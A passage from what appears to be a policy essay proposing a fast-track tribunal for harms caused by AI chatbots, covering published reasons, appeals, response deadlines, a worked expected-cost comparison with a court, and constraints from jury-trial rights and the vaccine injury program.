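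The tribunal should publish its reasons within days, including what the model did, how often, and how much the new filter helped. It could leave out names, private details of the conversation and instructions that would help someone misuse the model. Other developers could then run the same test on their own chatbots. Few existing sources of information about AI failures would be as useful to them. *Moffatt* was public but had no technical detail, and the incident reports California receives are confidential.

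Anyone who lost should be able to appeal. A court could review legal questions quickly, perhaps through a leapfrog appeal to the state's highest court, and a later trial could re-examine the facts. Even British Columbia's small tribunal faced 33 requests for court review in the year to March 2025. In one property dispute, a court sent a decision back and said tribunals must actively consider whether their procedure is fair when people represent themselves. A grieving family without a lawyer would need that protection at least as much as a property owner does.

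Short deadlines can be unfair to developers too. A plaintiff's lawyers could spend six months preparing a complaint about an obscure fault, and the company would then have only a few weeks to answer. The tribunal could partly prevent this by starting the response period only after the plaintiff had handed over all their evidence.

### When a quick mistake is better than a slow answer

A decision made in six weeks will be wrong more often than one made after a full trial. Whether this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many complaints are about real dangers.

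Suppose half of all complaints concern a dangerous feature that causes $4 million of harm a month. In the other half, the feature is harmless, and switching it off would cost $1 million a month. A tribunal decides after two months and is right 75% of the time. A court takes 30 months and is always right.

Without the tribunal, the feature stays on for 30 months and causes an expected $60 million in harm. With it, the two months before the tribunal rules cost an average of $4 million. Over the next 28 months, dangerous features that it wrongly leaves on cost an average of $14 million, and harmless ones that it wrongly switches off cost $3.5 million. The total is $21.5 million, so the tribunal is well worth having even though it gets a quarter of its cases wrong.

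| Share of complaints about a real danger | Average cost without the tribunal | Average cost with the tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60 million | $21.5 million |
| 5% | $6 million | $8.5 million |

If only one complaint in 20 is justified, the tribunal makes things worse, because it switches off too many harmless features. With these figures, it breaks even when about one in 13 is justified. The first check by the tribunal's staff would therefore be very important, because rejecting complaints that nobody could reproduce would take little effort and might raise the justified share well above that point.

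The calculation also favors small orders over large ones. A mistaken order to add a filter for teenagers may cost a company very little, while a mistaken order to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use could cost far more than $1 million a month. The tribunal should require much stronger evidence before ordering such a withdrawal, or leave the decision to a court.

### Jury rights

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits for damages, and most state constitutions have similar rules, so legislators could not simply send those cases to a panel of engineers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the federal securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. A federal AI tribunal that fined developers for carelessness would probably face the same objection.

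Temporary orders are legally safer because American judges have traditionally decided injunctions without a jury. The family in the earlier example could get a stricter filter within six weeks and still ask a jury for damages years later. Legislators would have to decide whether the jury could hear about the tribunal's findings. If it could, a developer might fight the temporary order as hard as a full lawsuit, and the six-week deadline would be very hard to keep.

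Under the American vaccine injury program, people who blame a vaccine for an injury generally have to bring their claim first to specialist officials at a federal court. They do not need to prove that anyone was careless, and if they reject the decision, they can still sue the manufacturer on limited grounds. A similar program for AI could pay families sooner and preserve their right to a jury, but as with any no-fault fund, other developers would learn little about safety from it.
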